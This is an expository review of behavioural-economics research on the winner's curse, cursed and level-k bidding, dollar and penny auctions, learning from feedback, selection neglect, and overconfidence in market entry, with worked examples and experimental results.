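Cursed bidders bid higher when they face more competition, although they should then be more suspicious of winning. With three bidders, the ordinary profit margin covers this mistake. Eyster and Rabin prove that in auctions with symmetrically distributed estimates, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, cursed bidders can lose money on average only if there are at least four of them. With enough bidders, even slightly cursed ones lose money. In the example, a χ of about 0.56 eliminates the winner's profit with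 five bidders, and a χ of about 0.20 does so with eleven.

Eyster and Rabin suggest that bidders could predict their rivals' bids correctly and still misunderstand what those bids mean. This could happen where newcomers can look up past bids but never learn what earlier bidders knew or how the winners fared. They defend the model mainly by arguing that it is simple and fits many experiments better than full rationality does.

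The mistake can also make people bid too little. If the company were worth three times as much to the buyer as to the owner, the best offer would be 100, because each increase would bring in better companies. A fully cursed buyer overlooks this and offers 75. Overconfidence or excitement would not obviously predict such a low offer.

The model has weaknesses too. The highest offer it allows in the original company problem is 37.5, well below what most people offered. It also implies that a cursed buyer would make an offer for a company known to be worth less to them than to its owner, which Eyster and Rabin find somewhat unlikely. The original version suits sealed bids better than contests with several stages, but *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends it to such contests.

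### Bidders who think only a step or two ahead

Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, drop the assumption that bidders predict their rivals' bids correctly. In level-k reasoning, people start from a crude picture of how others behave and improve on it in a few steps. A level-0 bidder does not think strategically and might bid at random. A level-1 bidder chooses the best reply to level-0 rivals, a level-2 bidder chooses the best reply to level-1 rivals, and so on. Most people in earlier experiments with other games looked like level 1 or level 2, and level 0 is mainly an assumption that level-1 bidders make about others.

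Level-1 bidders are subject to the winner's curse. They think their rivals bid at random, so they don't treat winning as a sign that they overestimated the prize, and they don't lower their bids to correct for it. The clearest case is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With five bidders whose estimates are off by up to $12, the equilibrium bid is $7.20 below the bidder's estimate. Level-1 bidders bid their full estimates, and if everyone does so, the winner loses an average of $4.

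Level-2 bidders, by contrast, bid $9 below their own estimates, which is lower than in equilibrium. They expect rivals to bid their full estimates, so they see that winning would mean those estimates were quite low. In a group with both overbidders and underbidders, the overbidders would tend to win.

Crawford and Iriberri also consider a level-0 bidder who bids their own estimate. This reverses the pattern, since a level-1 bidder who expects rivals to bid their estimates underbids, and a level-2 bidder overbids. The predictions therefore depend heavily on how researchers define level 0, and they have to defend that choice with evidence from other games. Crawford and Iriberri's preferred mixture consists mostly of level-1 bidders who expect rivals to bid at random.

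Level-k reasoning is meant to describe people's first attempts at an unfamiliar auction, and cursed equilibrium describes people who have had time to learn how others bid. Experience with rivals' bids should correct a level-1 bidder's beliefs, but it would not correct a cursed bidder's mistake.

Neither model accounts well for the company problem. Charness and Levin point out that a level-1 buyer who expects the owner to accept or refuse at random would offer zero, which is the correct offer but is based on faulty reasoning. Both models also attribute the mistake to beliefs about other people, so Charness and Levin ran an experiment with cards and no seller, and overbidding persisted. Crawford and Iriberri reply that people may approach a difficult problem about cards in much the same way as a problem about rivals.

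### The dollar auction

In the auctions above, bidders lose because they don't know what the prize is worth. *The Dollar Auction game*, by the economist Martin Shubik (1971), describes an auction for a dollar bill, whose value every bidder knows. Bids rise in steps of 5 cents. The highest bidder gets the dollar, and the two highest bidders both pay what they bid.

In Martin Shubik's dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest gets the dollar. Someone bids 5 cents, hoping for a 95-cent profit, and someone else bids 10 cents. Once the bids reach 50 and 55 cents, the auctioneer is sure of a profit, though each bidder could still gain by winning. Eventually Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob has bid a dollar. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents, but if she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only 5 cents. Bob would then lose a dollar by stopping, but only 10 cents by bidding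 $1.10 and winning. The same argument works at every higher price. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) reproduces Shubik's advice to play the game with a large crowd at a party, before "the propensity to calculate" sets in.

Ann's argument wrongly assumes that her next bid will win. It is not a sunk-cost fallacy, at least on its own, because a bidder who ignores the 95 cents could still win a dollar by committing 10 cents more. Whether she should bid depends on how likely Bob is to stop.

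Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, worked out what would happen if both bidders reasoned correctly. In one equilibrium, whoever is behind drops out with a probability of 10% at each turn, which is the 10-cent cost of a raise divided by the dollar prize. Each raise is then a fair lottery, since the bidder pays 10 cents for a 10% chance of a dollar. If the rival raises again, the bidder is back where they started and has an expected gain of zero from continuing. Since raising and stopping are worth the same on average, both bidders are willing to choose between them at random. The 10% stays the same however high the bids have gone, because past bids don't change the cost of another raise or the prize.

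Fair lotteries can still produce large losses. Once two people have bid, the chance that the price passes a dollar is 0.9^19, or about 14%, and the two bidders then pay more than $2 between them for a dollar. The auctioneer makes a profit in 39% of auctions in which two people bid. Someone who saw a dollar sell for $1.50 could not tell from that sale alone whether the bidders had been foolish or unlucky.

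Ødegaard and Zheng prove that no equilibrium of the dollar auction brings in more than the prize is worth on average, although Shubik had suspected that even rational bidding would. In the equilibrium that brings in the least, somebody bids 5 cents and everyone else stays out, because they expect that bidding would start a fight from which they would gain nothing. Which of the many equilibria a group reaches depends on what its members expect of one another, so Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation in classroom games may come from a failure to coordinate. Such a failure could explain even many long fights, but not average takings that stay above a dollar.

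Earlier theorists avoided escalation in their models by giving every bidder the same known spending limit. Bidders could then work backwards from the last affordable bid and see that a bidding war was pointless. Few real bidders know their rivals' limits, which may be one reason real auctions escalate.

### The penny auction

Penny auctions turned a similar game into a business. Augenblick, in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, models a site that charges a fee for each bid, often 75 cents, and restarts a short countdown after every bid. When the countdown ends, the last bidder also pays the item's final price, which starts at zero and rises by a small fixed amount with each bid. Unlike in the dollar auction, a loser can pay more than the winner. Somebody who joins late can win with a single bid, while a loser who has bid 200 times has spent $150.

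Write c for the bid fee and v for the value of the prize. If the price has reached p, the prize has a net value of v − p to the winner. A bid wins only if nobody bids after it. If the chance of that were greater than c/(v − p), everyone would want to bid, and so no bid would be likely to win. If it were smaller, nobody would bid. In any equilibrium in which bidding goes on past the opening stage, therefore, the chance that a bid wins is

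c/(v − p)

and bidders break even on average.

Some of these auctions keep the price at zero. If the prize is $100 and each bid costs 75 cents, a bid must then have a 0.75% chance of winning to break even. The auction lasts about 133 bids on average, which brings the site $100. As in the dollar auction, results vary widely. The site takes in less than $100 in about 63% of auctions and at least $300 in about 5%. If the price rises, the chance of winning must rise too. At a price of $20, a bid must have a 0.75/80, or 0.94%, chance of winning to break even.

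If bidders correctly judge how many people are bidding, that number doesn't affect the site's average revenue, because each person bids less often when there are more rivals. But a small misjudgement has a large effect. If twelve people are bidding and each believes there are eleven, the chance that a bid wins falls from 0.75% to 0.46%, so each 75-cent bid returns only 46 cents on average. Byers, Mitzenmacher and Zervas proposed this kind of error as an explanation for penny auction profits.

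### Adding the money already spent

Augenblick's own explanation is the sunk-cost fallacy. He assumes that bidders want to justify the money they have spent, and so act as if the prize were worth more to them the more they have spent on bids. Someone who has placed s bids behaves as if the prize were worth

v + θ × s × c

where θ (theta) measures how much of the sunk money they count. At θ = 0 they ignore it, as they should, and at θ = 1 they count every dollar.

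Suppose every bidder has placed 40 bids at 75 cents each, so each has sunk $30, and θ is 1. They all act as if the $100 prize were worth $130, so they keep bidding until a bid has only a 0.75/130 chance of winning, or 0.58%. The prize is still worth $100, so each 75-cent bid returns about 58 cents on average. Once everyone has sunk $100, a bid returns about 38 cents.

The bidders in this model are naive in two ways. They do not foresee that spending money will change how much they want the prize, much as the gamblers in Barberis's casino model do not foresee that they will abandon their plans. They also assume that their rivals value the prize as they do. Bidders who foresaw their later overbidding would join only if they expected some compensation for it, and the site's profit would disappear.

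The fallacy raises the site's average revenue less than the 58 cents might suggest, because bidders start with no sunk costs and most auctions end before anyone has spent much. If ten people share the bids equally and count every dollar they have sunk, the formula gives average revenue of about $111 on a $100 prize, and only about 7% of auctions last until each has spent $30. With two bidders, who build up sunk costs much faster, average revenue is about $200. The fallacy alone therefore can't explain large average profits at a site with many bidders per auction.

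If sunk costs cause the losses, the first bids should be close to fair and later ones should get steadily worse. Other explanations predict losses from the start. Someone who would pay $10 for the pleasure of winning acts throughout the auction as if the $100 prize were worth $110, so every bid returns 68 cents. A constant taste for risk, or a constant error about the number of rivals, would also lower returns from the first bid.

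Bidders' returns can worsen during an auction even if they ignore their sunk costs. In Nanney's *Entertainment Shopping* (2010), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, new bidders join partway through and those already bidding fail to allow for them. The existing bidders' error and losses grow as the auction continues. Distinguishing this explanation from sunk costs requires records of individual bidders, which can show whether the same person is slower to quit an auction in which they have spent more.

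## Experiments on the winner's curse and on learning from feedback

According to the models, bidders lose money if they ignore that winning suggests they overestimated the prize, and they lose more as rivals join in. Economists can test this in a laboratory because they set the value of the prize themselves, whereas oil companies may not learn what a tract was worth until years after the sale. Economists can also repeat the auction dozens of times to see whether people learn.

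### Jars of coins

In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars to MBA students at Boston University. Some jars held coins and others held objects such as paper clips, which the researchers valued at four cents each. Every jar was worth $8, but the students did not know this. The researchers ran 48 auctions, four in each of 12 classes. Students submitted sealed bids and also estimated each jar's value, with a $2 prize for the best estimate in the class. Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse* that the average estimate was $5.13 and the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average.

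On average, the students undervalued the jars by more than a third. A student who bid the average estimate and won would have made almost $3. But the highest bid wins, and it came from a student whose estimate was far above the average.

The students saw no results until the end, so the experiment shows how people bid before they have had a chance to learn. It can't show why the winners overbid. They may have overlooked the winner's curse, but they may also have wanted to win in front of their classmates.

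### Auctions with a known margin of error

John Kagel, Dan Levin and their colleagues replaced the jars with a prize whose value they drew at random between two limits that everybody knew. They gave each bidder a private estimate that could fall anywhere within a known distance of the true value, so the subjects had all the information a rational bidder needs. The subjects started with about $10, saw the bids after each auction, and had to stop bidding if they lost all their money.

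Subjects typically bid in groups of three to five before moving to groups of six or seven. Thaler reports that when winners paid their own bids, the small groups made 65% of the profit that equilibrium bidding would have earned. The large groups lost 88 cents per auction, while equilibrium bidding would have earned $4.68. When winners paid the second-highest bid, the small groups made 53% of the equilibrium profit and the large groups lost $2.15 per auction. People bid more aggressively in the larger groups, although they should have bid more cautiously.

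Eyster and Rabin's cursed equilibrium roughly reproduces this pattern. Its parameter χ measures how much bidders neglect the link between rivals' bids and rivals' information. With χ at 0.45, the formula for the jar auction predicts that winners in groups of three make 70% of the equilibrium profit, while winners in groups of seven lose 29 cents for every dollar that equilibrium bidders would make. The large groups in the experiment lost 19 cents for every such dollar. The fit is worse for groups of four and five, where the formula predicts only 44% and 19% of the equilibrium profit.

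The subjects had found bids that made money in small groups, but they did not adjust them when the group grew. Dyer, Kagel and Levin found something similar with experts. In construction, the lowest bid wins the contract, so the winner tends to be the firm that most underestimated its costs. Managers from construction firms did no better than students in experimental auctions of this kind. Firms that bid so badly on real contracts would soon go bankrupt. Dyer and colleagues concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for familiar kinds of work, which they couldn't apply to an abstract auction.

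Other evidence suggests that experience helps mainly in familiar settings. Charness and Levin cite a finding by Kagel and Levin that "super-experienced" subjects avoided the winner's curse. They also cite Glenn Harrison and John List, who found that experienced people mostly avoided the curse when bidding in their usual role but often overbid in an unfamiliar one.

The $10 starting balance makes the results harder to interpret. A bidder who has $3 left and overpays by $10 loses only $3, so anyone close to bankruptcy risks little by bidding recklessly. This could explain some of the overbidding by people who were already losing, but not their initial losses.

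### A hundred attempts at the same problem

In the company problem, where the best offer is zero, over 90% of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects made a positive offer, whether or not they had money at stake.

Sheryl Ball, Max Bazerman and John Carroll tested whether practice would help. They gave 69 MBA students at Northwestern University 20 attempts each and paid them for good results. After every attempt, a computer showed the company's true value, whether the owner had accepted, and the profit or loss. Five students, or 7%, learned to offer a dollar or less, starting on average at the eighth attempt. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly towards the end.

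Brit Grosskopf, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Bazerman then tried to teach people to understand the problem, in experiments published in 2007. Their subjects, aged 18 to 60 and from the Boston area, made 100 offers each. In one version, the researchers varied how much more the company was worth to the buyer than to the owner, so that the best offer was sometimes zero and sometimes 100. They also asked people to compare different versions of the problem, showed them a full history of their choices and results, and replaced the computer with a human opponent. None of this improved their understanding of the task.

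Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf suspected that the feedback varied too much for people to learn from it. A buyer who always offers 60 loses an average of 9 per attempt, with a standard deviation of 21. If the buyer instead saw the average result of offering 60 for each of ten companies, it would be negative about nine times out of ten.

*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2008) reported that people did significantly better when the feedback varied less. Subjects again made 100 offers, and some saw average results. This supports the view that noisy feedback helps the mistake persist, but it does not show that noise is the only cause, because clearer feedback improved performance but did not eliminate the mistake. Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015), in *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, reviewed nine studies of the company problem, including this one, and found that the winner's curse persisted in all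 nine.

Casari and colleagues also tested whether people do better when they can talk the problem over. They used an easy version, in which the company had five possible values, and a difficult one with a hundred. Subjects first made six offers alone, then 20 more, either alone or in groups of three.

| Offers that lose money on average | Individuals | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 18% | 10% |
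| Difficult version | 66% | 61% |

Individuals did not improve during the 20 rounds of either version. Groups of three tended to adopt the middle of their members' proposals, so they did well when most members already understood the problem. In the difficult version, when only one member proposed an offer that would not lose money on average, the group still chose a losing offer 18 times out of 24.

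### Correcting the last mistake

The offers may fail to improve because people respond to feedback in a way that seems sensible but doesn't help. In 2005, Reinhard Selten, Klaus Abbink and Ricarda Cox applied learning direction theory to the company problem. The theory assumes that people ask what would have worked better last time and move in that direction, like an archer who misses to the left and then aims further right.

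Suppose a buyer offers 60 and the owner accepts because the company is worth 35. The buyer could have bought it for 35, so next time they offer less. If the company is worth 80, the owner refuses. An offer of 80 would have bought something worth 120 to the buyer, so next time they offer more. A buyer who adjusts after every result, by equal steps in both directions, will drift towards an offer of 50 and never get near zero. The owner accepts an offer of 50 half the time, and the buyer then loses 12.5 on average.

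Bids in Charness and Levin's experiments followed this pattern. In one version, after failing to buy, subjects raised their next bid 46% of the time and lowered it 19%. After losing money, they raised it 17% of the time and lowered it 52%. Even after a profit, more people lowered their bid than raised it. Over the whole experiment, increases and decreases were about equally common.

Cosma and Panaccione (2026), in *The Archer in the Mist*, studied the same habit under harder conditions. They analysed data from 376 students in Jena, half of them buyers and half sellers, who played 30 rounds. In every round, the computer set the seller's valuation at a new percentage of the company's value to the buyer, from 10% to 90%, and told both sides the percentage. Buyers learned the company's value only if the seller accepted. Below 50%, the best offer equalled the seller's highest possible valuation,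 so it rose from about 10 at 10% to about 40 at 40%. Above 50%, the best offer was zero. Buyers mostly offered too little below 50% and too much above it.

Cosma and Panaccione predicted that buyers would not raise an offer after an acceptance or lower it after a refusal. This prediction fitted 65.6% of the buyers' decisions, compared with 57.2% expected by chance. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and it may overstate how much people react to their results. Sellers accept high offers more often than low ones, and an unusually high offer is likely to be followed by a lower one even if the buyer ignores the result. Cosma and Panaccione calculated the chance figure by randomly shuffling the sellers' decisions, which does not account for this effect. The same effect may explain part of the pattern in the bids in Charness and Levin's experiment.

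### Taking away the seller

In cursed equilibrium and level-k reasoning, bidders overpay because they misjudge other people. Charness and Levin tested this explanation with a task that involved no other people. They recruited 388 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and showed each one 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards over and shuffled them. The subject then named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the subject paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise nothing happened. The arithmetic is the same as in the company problem, so the best bid is zero.

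Subjects made 60 bids each, half of them in a simpler game where half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. A bid of 50 wins the same cards as a bid of 0 but costs more, so only 0 and 99 are sensible bids. Bidding 99 gives an equal chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99, for an average loss of 24.75.

Charness and Levin were concerned that people might avoid bidding zero because it was boring, so they ran both games again with every card worth 20 more, which meant the best bid made a small profit on average. They also wrote out the choices in the simpler game as lotteries and asked 86 other people to pick one of four.

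| Task | Best choice | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cards worth 0 to 99 | Bid 0 | 8% to 40% |
| 100 cards worth 20 to 119 | Bid 40 | 2% to 3% |
| Cards worth 0 or 99 | Bid 0 | 30% to 59% |
| Cards worth 20 or 119 | Bid 20 | 49% to 58% |
| Lotteries matching cards worth 0 or 99 | Safe option | 85% |
| Lotteries matching cards worth 20 or 119 | Safe option | 75% |

The ranges reflect the order of the games and the level of detail in the instructions. People who received more worked examples made better bids in most versions. But when the cards were worth 20 to 119, over 80% of bids were too high regardless of the instructions.

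Subjects learned part of the problem. In the game with cards worth 0 or 99, pointless bids between the two values fell from 17% in the first ten rounds to 4% in the last ten, but the share of zero bids rose only slightly. A subject who saw that a bid of 50 was pointless but still bid 99 lost more than twice as much per round as one who bid 68 in the game with 100 values.

The results are a problem for both theories. Subjects had no rival or seller whose thinking they could misjudge, and they still overbid. Even if the computer counts as a seller, both theories predict a bid of zero when the cards are worth 0 or 99. A fully cursed bidder would value every card at one and a half times the average, or 74.25. They would expect a bid of 0 to win half the time, for an average gain of about 37, and a bid of 99 to win every time, for a loss of about 25. Yet many subjects bid 99. In the game with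 cards worth 20 to 119, full cursedness predicts a bid of 62.5, which nearly matches the average of 62.6 with the shorter instructions, but evidently for the wrong reason.

Eyster and Rabin can reply that their underlying idea still holds. They say that cursed bidders may not look for the connection between an accepted offer and a low value, and people can miss that connection with cards as easily as with sellers. But their formal model does not express this claim about reasoning.

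Charness and Levin conclude that people struggle with contingent reasoning, which here means working out what a card must be worth if the bid wins it. The lotteries support this, because they state the consequences of each bid and most people then choose well. This result also counts against the idea that people bid high because they liked the gamble, though the fifth or so who still chose badly may have liked it. One weakness of the comparison is that the lotteries were a single question with four options, one of them plainly safe, whereas bidders had to think of bidding zero themselves.

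### Telling bidders whether they have won

Moser (2019), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, objects that turning bids into lotteries changes the whole structure of the game, so he kept the auction and gave bidders one more piece of information.

His 72 subjects in Regensburg bid in pairs. Each received a private number, either from 0 to 10 or from 50 to 60, and the prize was worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. Someone who ignores what winning reveals will bid their own number plus 30, the average of the other person's number. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person bids twice their own number.

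Suppose two people with the numbers 5 and 3 both bid 30 more than their number. The first wins and pays 33 for a prize worth 8. If the numbers are 55 and 58, the second person wins and pays 85 for a prize worth 113. The first person could have bid 110, twice their own number, which would have beaten the rival's 88 and brought a gain of 25. Economists call this missed profit the loser's curse. In Moser's first stage, 59% of wins with a low number lost money, and 56% of losing bids with a high number missed a profit.

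In the second stage, subjects faced the same 15 auctions again. Half of them learned whether each of their bids had been higher than their opponent's, but not what they had earned. They could then change the bid. Cursed bidders should have no use for this information, because they see no connection between a rival's bid and what the rival knows. But knowing that they had won helped subjects work out what winning meant. Those with low numbers lowered their bids 79% of the time on learning that they had won, compared with 42% of the time for those with high numbers, for whom lowering the bid was usually a mistake.

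The information also made some bids worse. Subjects who learned they had lost mostly raised their bids, even when their own number was low and they had been right to lose. Moser suggests they may have been disappointed at losing. This fits the habit of correcting the last mistake, and it means more feedback does not always improve decisions.

Economists have also tried to separate the effects of poor reasoning from those of wrong beliefs about rivals. Asen Ivanov, Levin and Muriel Niederle had subjects bid against a computer that copied their own earlier bids, so they had good reason to know how it would behave. They overbid as much as before. But Colin Camerer, Salvatore Nunnari and Thomas Palfrey showed that models based on beliefs still fit those results well if people also make random errors in responding to their beliefs. Koch and Penczynski varied the two causes separately, simplifying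 the reasoning in one version and providing computer opponents with a known strategy in another. According to Moser, both changes reduced the winner's curse.

Wrong beliefs about rivals therefore probably add to the losses in auctions with several bidders, but they cannot be necessary for the mistake, since people also make it with a deck of cards and no rivals.

### Do losing bidders learn or leave?

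Average losses can shrink over a series of auctions even if nobody learns, because bidders who overpay may go bankrupt and leave. Suppose six of ten bidders overpay by $4 whenever they win and the other four never overpay. The average overpayment across the ten is $2.40. If three of the six go bankrupt and leave, the average among the remaining seven falls to $1.71.

Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006) found in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects* that bankruptcies removed some bidders from the experiments, and that people who had earned less were also less likely to return for later sessions. The "experienced" bidders in such research are therefore partly selected for having done better earlier. Among inexperienced bidders, those with lower college admission test scores, women, and economics and business students were more prone to the winner's curse.

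Estimates that correct for bidders leaving the experiment show inexperienced individuals adjusting to the winner's curse much faster than uncorrected estimates do. Because some losers leave and some of those who stay improve, a researcher who sees only the average bid in each session can misjudge both the effect of departures and the amount of learning.

People also seem reluctant to choose to leave. Buyers in the company problem can sit out any round by offering zero, but most do not. Charness and Levin suggest that people raise their bids after a round in which nothing happens partly because they want some action. Laboratory subjects have little else to do, so they may bid more often than people with other things to do.

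### Learning only from those who went ahead

People can also learn from others before they risk their own money, but they often see only a selected set of cases. Winners tend to be much more visible than people who lose or sensibly stay out. Selection neglect means treating these visible cases as if they were representative.

The economist Philippe Jehiel modelled this in 2018, using investors. In a simplified example, a project costs $40 and returns either $100 or nothing, with equal probability. Everyone who looks at a project forms a favourable or unfavourable opinion, which is right two times out of three. If your opinion is unfavourable, the project has a one in three chance of success. It is then worth about $33 on average, less than it costs, so turning it down is the better choice.

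Now suppose you don't know how reliable your opinion is, and you check it against past projects that would have given you the same unfavourable impression. The only ones on record are those that somebody else invested in because their own opinion was favourable. Your opinion and theirs cancel out, so half of those projects succeeded. They returned $50 on average, which makes the new project look like a good investment, so you invest, with an expected loss of $7.

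As more people invest despite an unfavourable opinion, more bad projects enter the record, which makes it less misleading. In this example, the process settles when 40% of the people with unfavourable opinions invest. At that point, the recorded projects return exactly $40 on average, and the people who invest still lose $7 each time. They never discover the error because rejected projects do not appear in the record.

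Jehiel also showed that rational investors lead the others to make more bad investments. If half of the people in the example are rational and always turn down unfavourable projects, the record contains fewer failures, and the other half invest in 80% of their unfavourable projects instead of 40%.

In a 2024 paper, Kai Barron, Steffen Huck and Jehiel tested the idea with laboratory investment games in which people could learn from others' results. They found strong evidence of selection neglect, and several of the model's predictions held. Selection neglect may also affect gamblers, who might hear about a friend's winning parlay but not about the ones that lost. The experiments do not show how much betting this accounts for, because investment games lack the entertainment of gambling and its very small chances of a large win.

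### Small stakes and student subjects

Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects offered somewhat less when real money was at stake, but most still offered between 50 and 75. Even when subjects are paid, though, a mistake may cost them little. Charness and Levin paid subjects 10 cents per unit for three rounds out of every 30. With cards worth 20 to 119, someone who always bid around 62 instead of the ideal 40 gave up only about 40 cents on average over 30 rounds. Such a small loss gives subjects little reason to think hard and makes the better bid difficult to discover.

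The stakes were higher in the game with cards worth 0 or 99. People who bid 99 every time lost about $7.40 of their $15 starting sum on average over 30 rounds, and many people still did so. The experimenters had provided the money, which may have encouraged risk taking. After the lottery experiment, subjects told Charness and Levin informally that they would have been more cautious with their own money.

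Students do not appear to be unusually bad at these problems. The construction managers did no better, and the Boston adults who made 100 offers had varied backgrounds. But a laboratory session lasts only an hour or two, and bidders elsewhere can take advice, study past sales or stop. Researchers also recruit and pay their subjects, whereas people in casinos and online auctions choose to be there. These people may be more prone to such mistakes than the average student, or may enjoy the game more.

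## Experiments on overconfidence and the decision to enter

The subjects in the winner's curse experiments had agreed to take part before they saw an auction. Outside the laboratory, people choose which contests to enter, and they may choose badly because they overestimate their chances. Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, cite a survey of nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% thought businesses like theirs had chances that good. About three quarters of new businesses are gone after five years. These figures can't show that confidence causes people to enter, because someone might start a business for other reasons and become confident afterwards. In 1999, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment designed to test this directly.

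### A market with too few places

Camerer and Lovallo ran eight sessions with 12 to 16 people each. In every round, each person had $10 and learned whether the market had two, four, six or eight places. Everyone then decided at the same time whether to enter. People who stayed out kept their $10. The experimenters ranked those who entered, and those ranked high enough to get a place shared $50, with higher ranks earning more. In a market with four places, for example, the top four earned $20, $15, $10 and $5, and everyone ranked lower lost their $10.

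If nine people enter a market with four places, the four winners gain $50 in total, the other five lose $50 in total, and the entrants as a group break even. Each additional entrant costs the group $10.

In each session, chance determined the ranks in 12 rounds and skill determined them in the other 12. Camerer and Lovallo measured skill with puzzles in two sessions and with a quiz on sports and current events in the other six. Nobody learned their rank until the end. Because the same people played both kinds of round, a general liking for risk should have raised entry equally in both. Subjects also forecast how many people would enter each round, so the experimenters could tell whether those who did had expected too few entrants.

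Before signing up, the recruits for half of the sessions knew that their pay would depend on their skill, while the other recruits knew only that they could earn money.

The experimenters' main measure was the total profit of all entrants in a round. It averaged $16.87 when chance set the ranks and −$1.56 when skill did, according to *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (2019) by Danková and Servátka, who later repeated the experiment twice. The difference of about $18 corresponds to nearly two extra entrants per round.

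| Average total profit per round | Recruits told that skill would pay? | Ranks set by chance | Ranks set by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | No | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Camerer and Lovallo | Yes | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Repeat in New Zealand (NZ dollars) | No | 25.21 | 23.75 |
| Repeat in New Zealand (NZ dollars) | Yes | 33.33 | 28.54 |
| Repeat in the Czech Republic (korunas ÷ 10) | No | 26.04 | 21.04 |
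| Repeat in the Czech Republic (korunas ÷ 10) | Yes | 21.04 | 20.42 |

(Camerer and Lovallo's two figures for skill average −$1.15, not −$1.56, so one of the published numbers is probably slightly off.)

Entrants as a group lost money only when skill determined their ranks and subjects had signed up knowing that it would. In that case they lost roughly a dollar each per round. Most subjects forecast the number of entrants without bias, so underestimating the competition doesn't explain the losses. Entrants seem to have expected other people to lose instead.

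### Forgetting who else has entered

Camerer and Lovallo called the error behind the worst result "reference group neglect". People who sign up for a quiz because they are good at quizzes compare themselves with people in general, even though their competitors signed up for the same reason.

Suppose quiz scores in the population run from 1 to 20, all equally common, and you usually score 13. You beat 60% of people, so in a random group of ten you would expect to come about fourth and win a place in a market with four. But if only people with above-average scores enter, the ten entrants might have scores from 11 to 20. All ten are right that they are above the population average, but the average among them is 15.5. You come eighth and lose $10, and the ten entrants together have a net loss of $10.

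People can make this mistake without overestimating their own scores. It is closer to the selection neglect of Jehiel's investors, who overlooked how the recorded projects had been selected.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions had only male subjects. Danková and Servátka ran the experiment with equal numbers of women and men, 118 people in New Zealand and 112 in the Czech Republic. Profits were again lower when skill determined the ranks, but the differences were small and could easily have been due to chance. In New Zealand, an average of 6.26 people entered when skill determined the ranks and 5.75 when ranks were random.

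Telling recruits that skill would earn them money did not increase entry either. In New Zealand it reduced entry, because women recruited with this information entered only 27% of the time, compared with 43% for women recruited without it. The informed women scored lower on the sports and current events quiz than the men in the same sessions, so they were right to be cautious. In the Czech experiment, which used an addition task on which men and women did equally well, women entered about half the time whether or not they had been told this when recruited.

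Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not carry over to groups of women and men. But the presence of women may not fully explain the difference, since the men in their experiments did not respond to skill significantly more than the women did. Their experiments also differed from the original in country, decade and quiz questions. All three experiments had only eight sessions, and rounds played by the same dozen people are not independent evidence, so the original result was probably less certain than its statistics suggest.

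Other evidence still links confidence to entry. In an entry experiment in Panama, reported in *Overconfidence, Misjudgment, and Market Entry* (2019), overconfidence helped determine who entered. The participants included entrepreneurs, salespeople, MBA students and members of criminal gangs.

### Misjudging oneself or misjudging the field

Overconfidence and reference group neglect both lead to too much entry, so researchers can't distinguish them by entry rates alone. Schüßler (2018), in *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition*, varied them separately with 189 subjects in Munich. Subjects added two-digit numbers for three minutes and could choose to earn either 50 cents per correct answer, or a euro per correct answer if they beat an opponent and nothing otherwise. Half first learned their own earlier score and the scores of the group from which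 their opponent would come. Separately, half faced an opponent drawn from the whole group, and half faced one who had also chosen to compete.

Feedback corrected part of the error in people's beliefs about their own scores and other people's. Facing an opponent who had chosen to compete made much less difference, although those opponents were better on average. In most of Schüßler's analyses, people did not significantly lower their estimated chance of winning, and in one they lowered it by only 3 percentage points. Against these opponents, people were about 5 points less likely to compete. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop of as much as 17 points.

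Schüßler found no excess entry overall. A third of the subjects competed, and competing would have been profitable for 36%. She suspected that asking people to estimate their chances before every round had made them think harder, so she ran further sessions with 158 people who made no estimates before choosing. In those sessions, feedback reduced the share who competed by about 20 percentage points. This supports the idea that mistaken beliefs lead people to enter contests, at least when nothing prompts them to examine those beliefs first.

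### Easy contests fill up and hard ones do not

People are overconfident only about some tasks. Don Moore and his colleagues found that people enter competitions too often when the task looks easy and too rarely when it looks hard. In Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, 160 people took an easy quiz and a hard one, each with ten questions. In groups of 40, they then chose which quiz to compete on, with a $90 prize for one and a $45 prize for the other. The higher they ranked among those who chose the same quiz, the better their chance of winning.

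About two thirds chose the easy quiz, and 64% did so even when it carried the smaller prize. The easy contest was therefore crowded, and entering it was worth $2.52 on average, compared with $5.09 for the hard one. Of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz, 74 would have done better in the hard one. Most had predicted that the easy quiz would be more popular.

On the easy quiz, these people underestimated their own scores, thinking they had got 5.9 questions right on average when they had got 7.0. They entered because they underestimated other people's scores even more.

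Moore and Cain explained this pattern in 2007. Suppose everyone expects to score about 5 out of 10 on an unfamiliar quiz, but it turns out to be easy and everyone scores 8. Most of the answers come to you quickly, so you raise your estimate of your own score to 7. You know less about how other people found it, so you raise your estimate of their scores only to 6. You now think you did better than average, even though you underestimated your own score. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 2, the same reasoning leads you to guess 3 for yourself and 4 for the others, and you stay out of the competition. These errors can arise without vanity or carelessness, because people know more about themselves than about their rivals.

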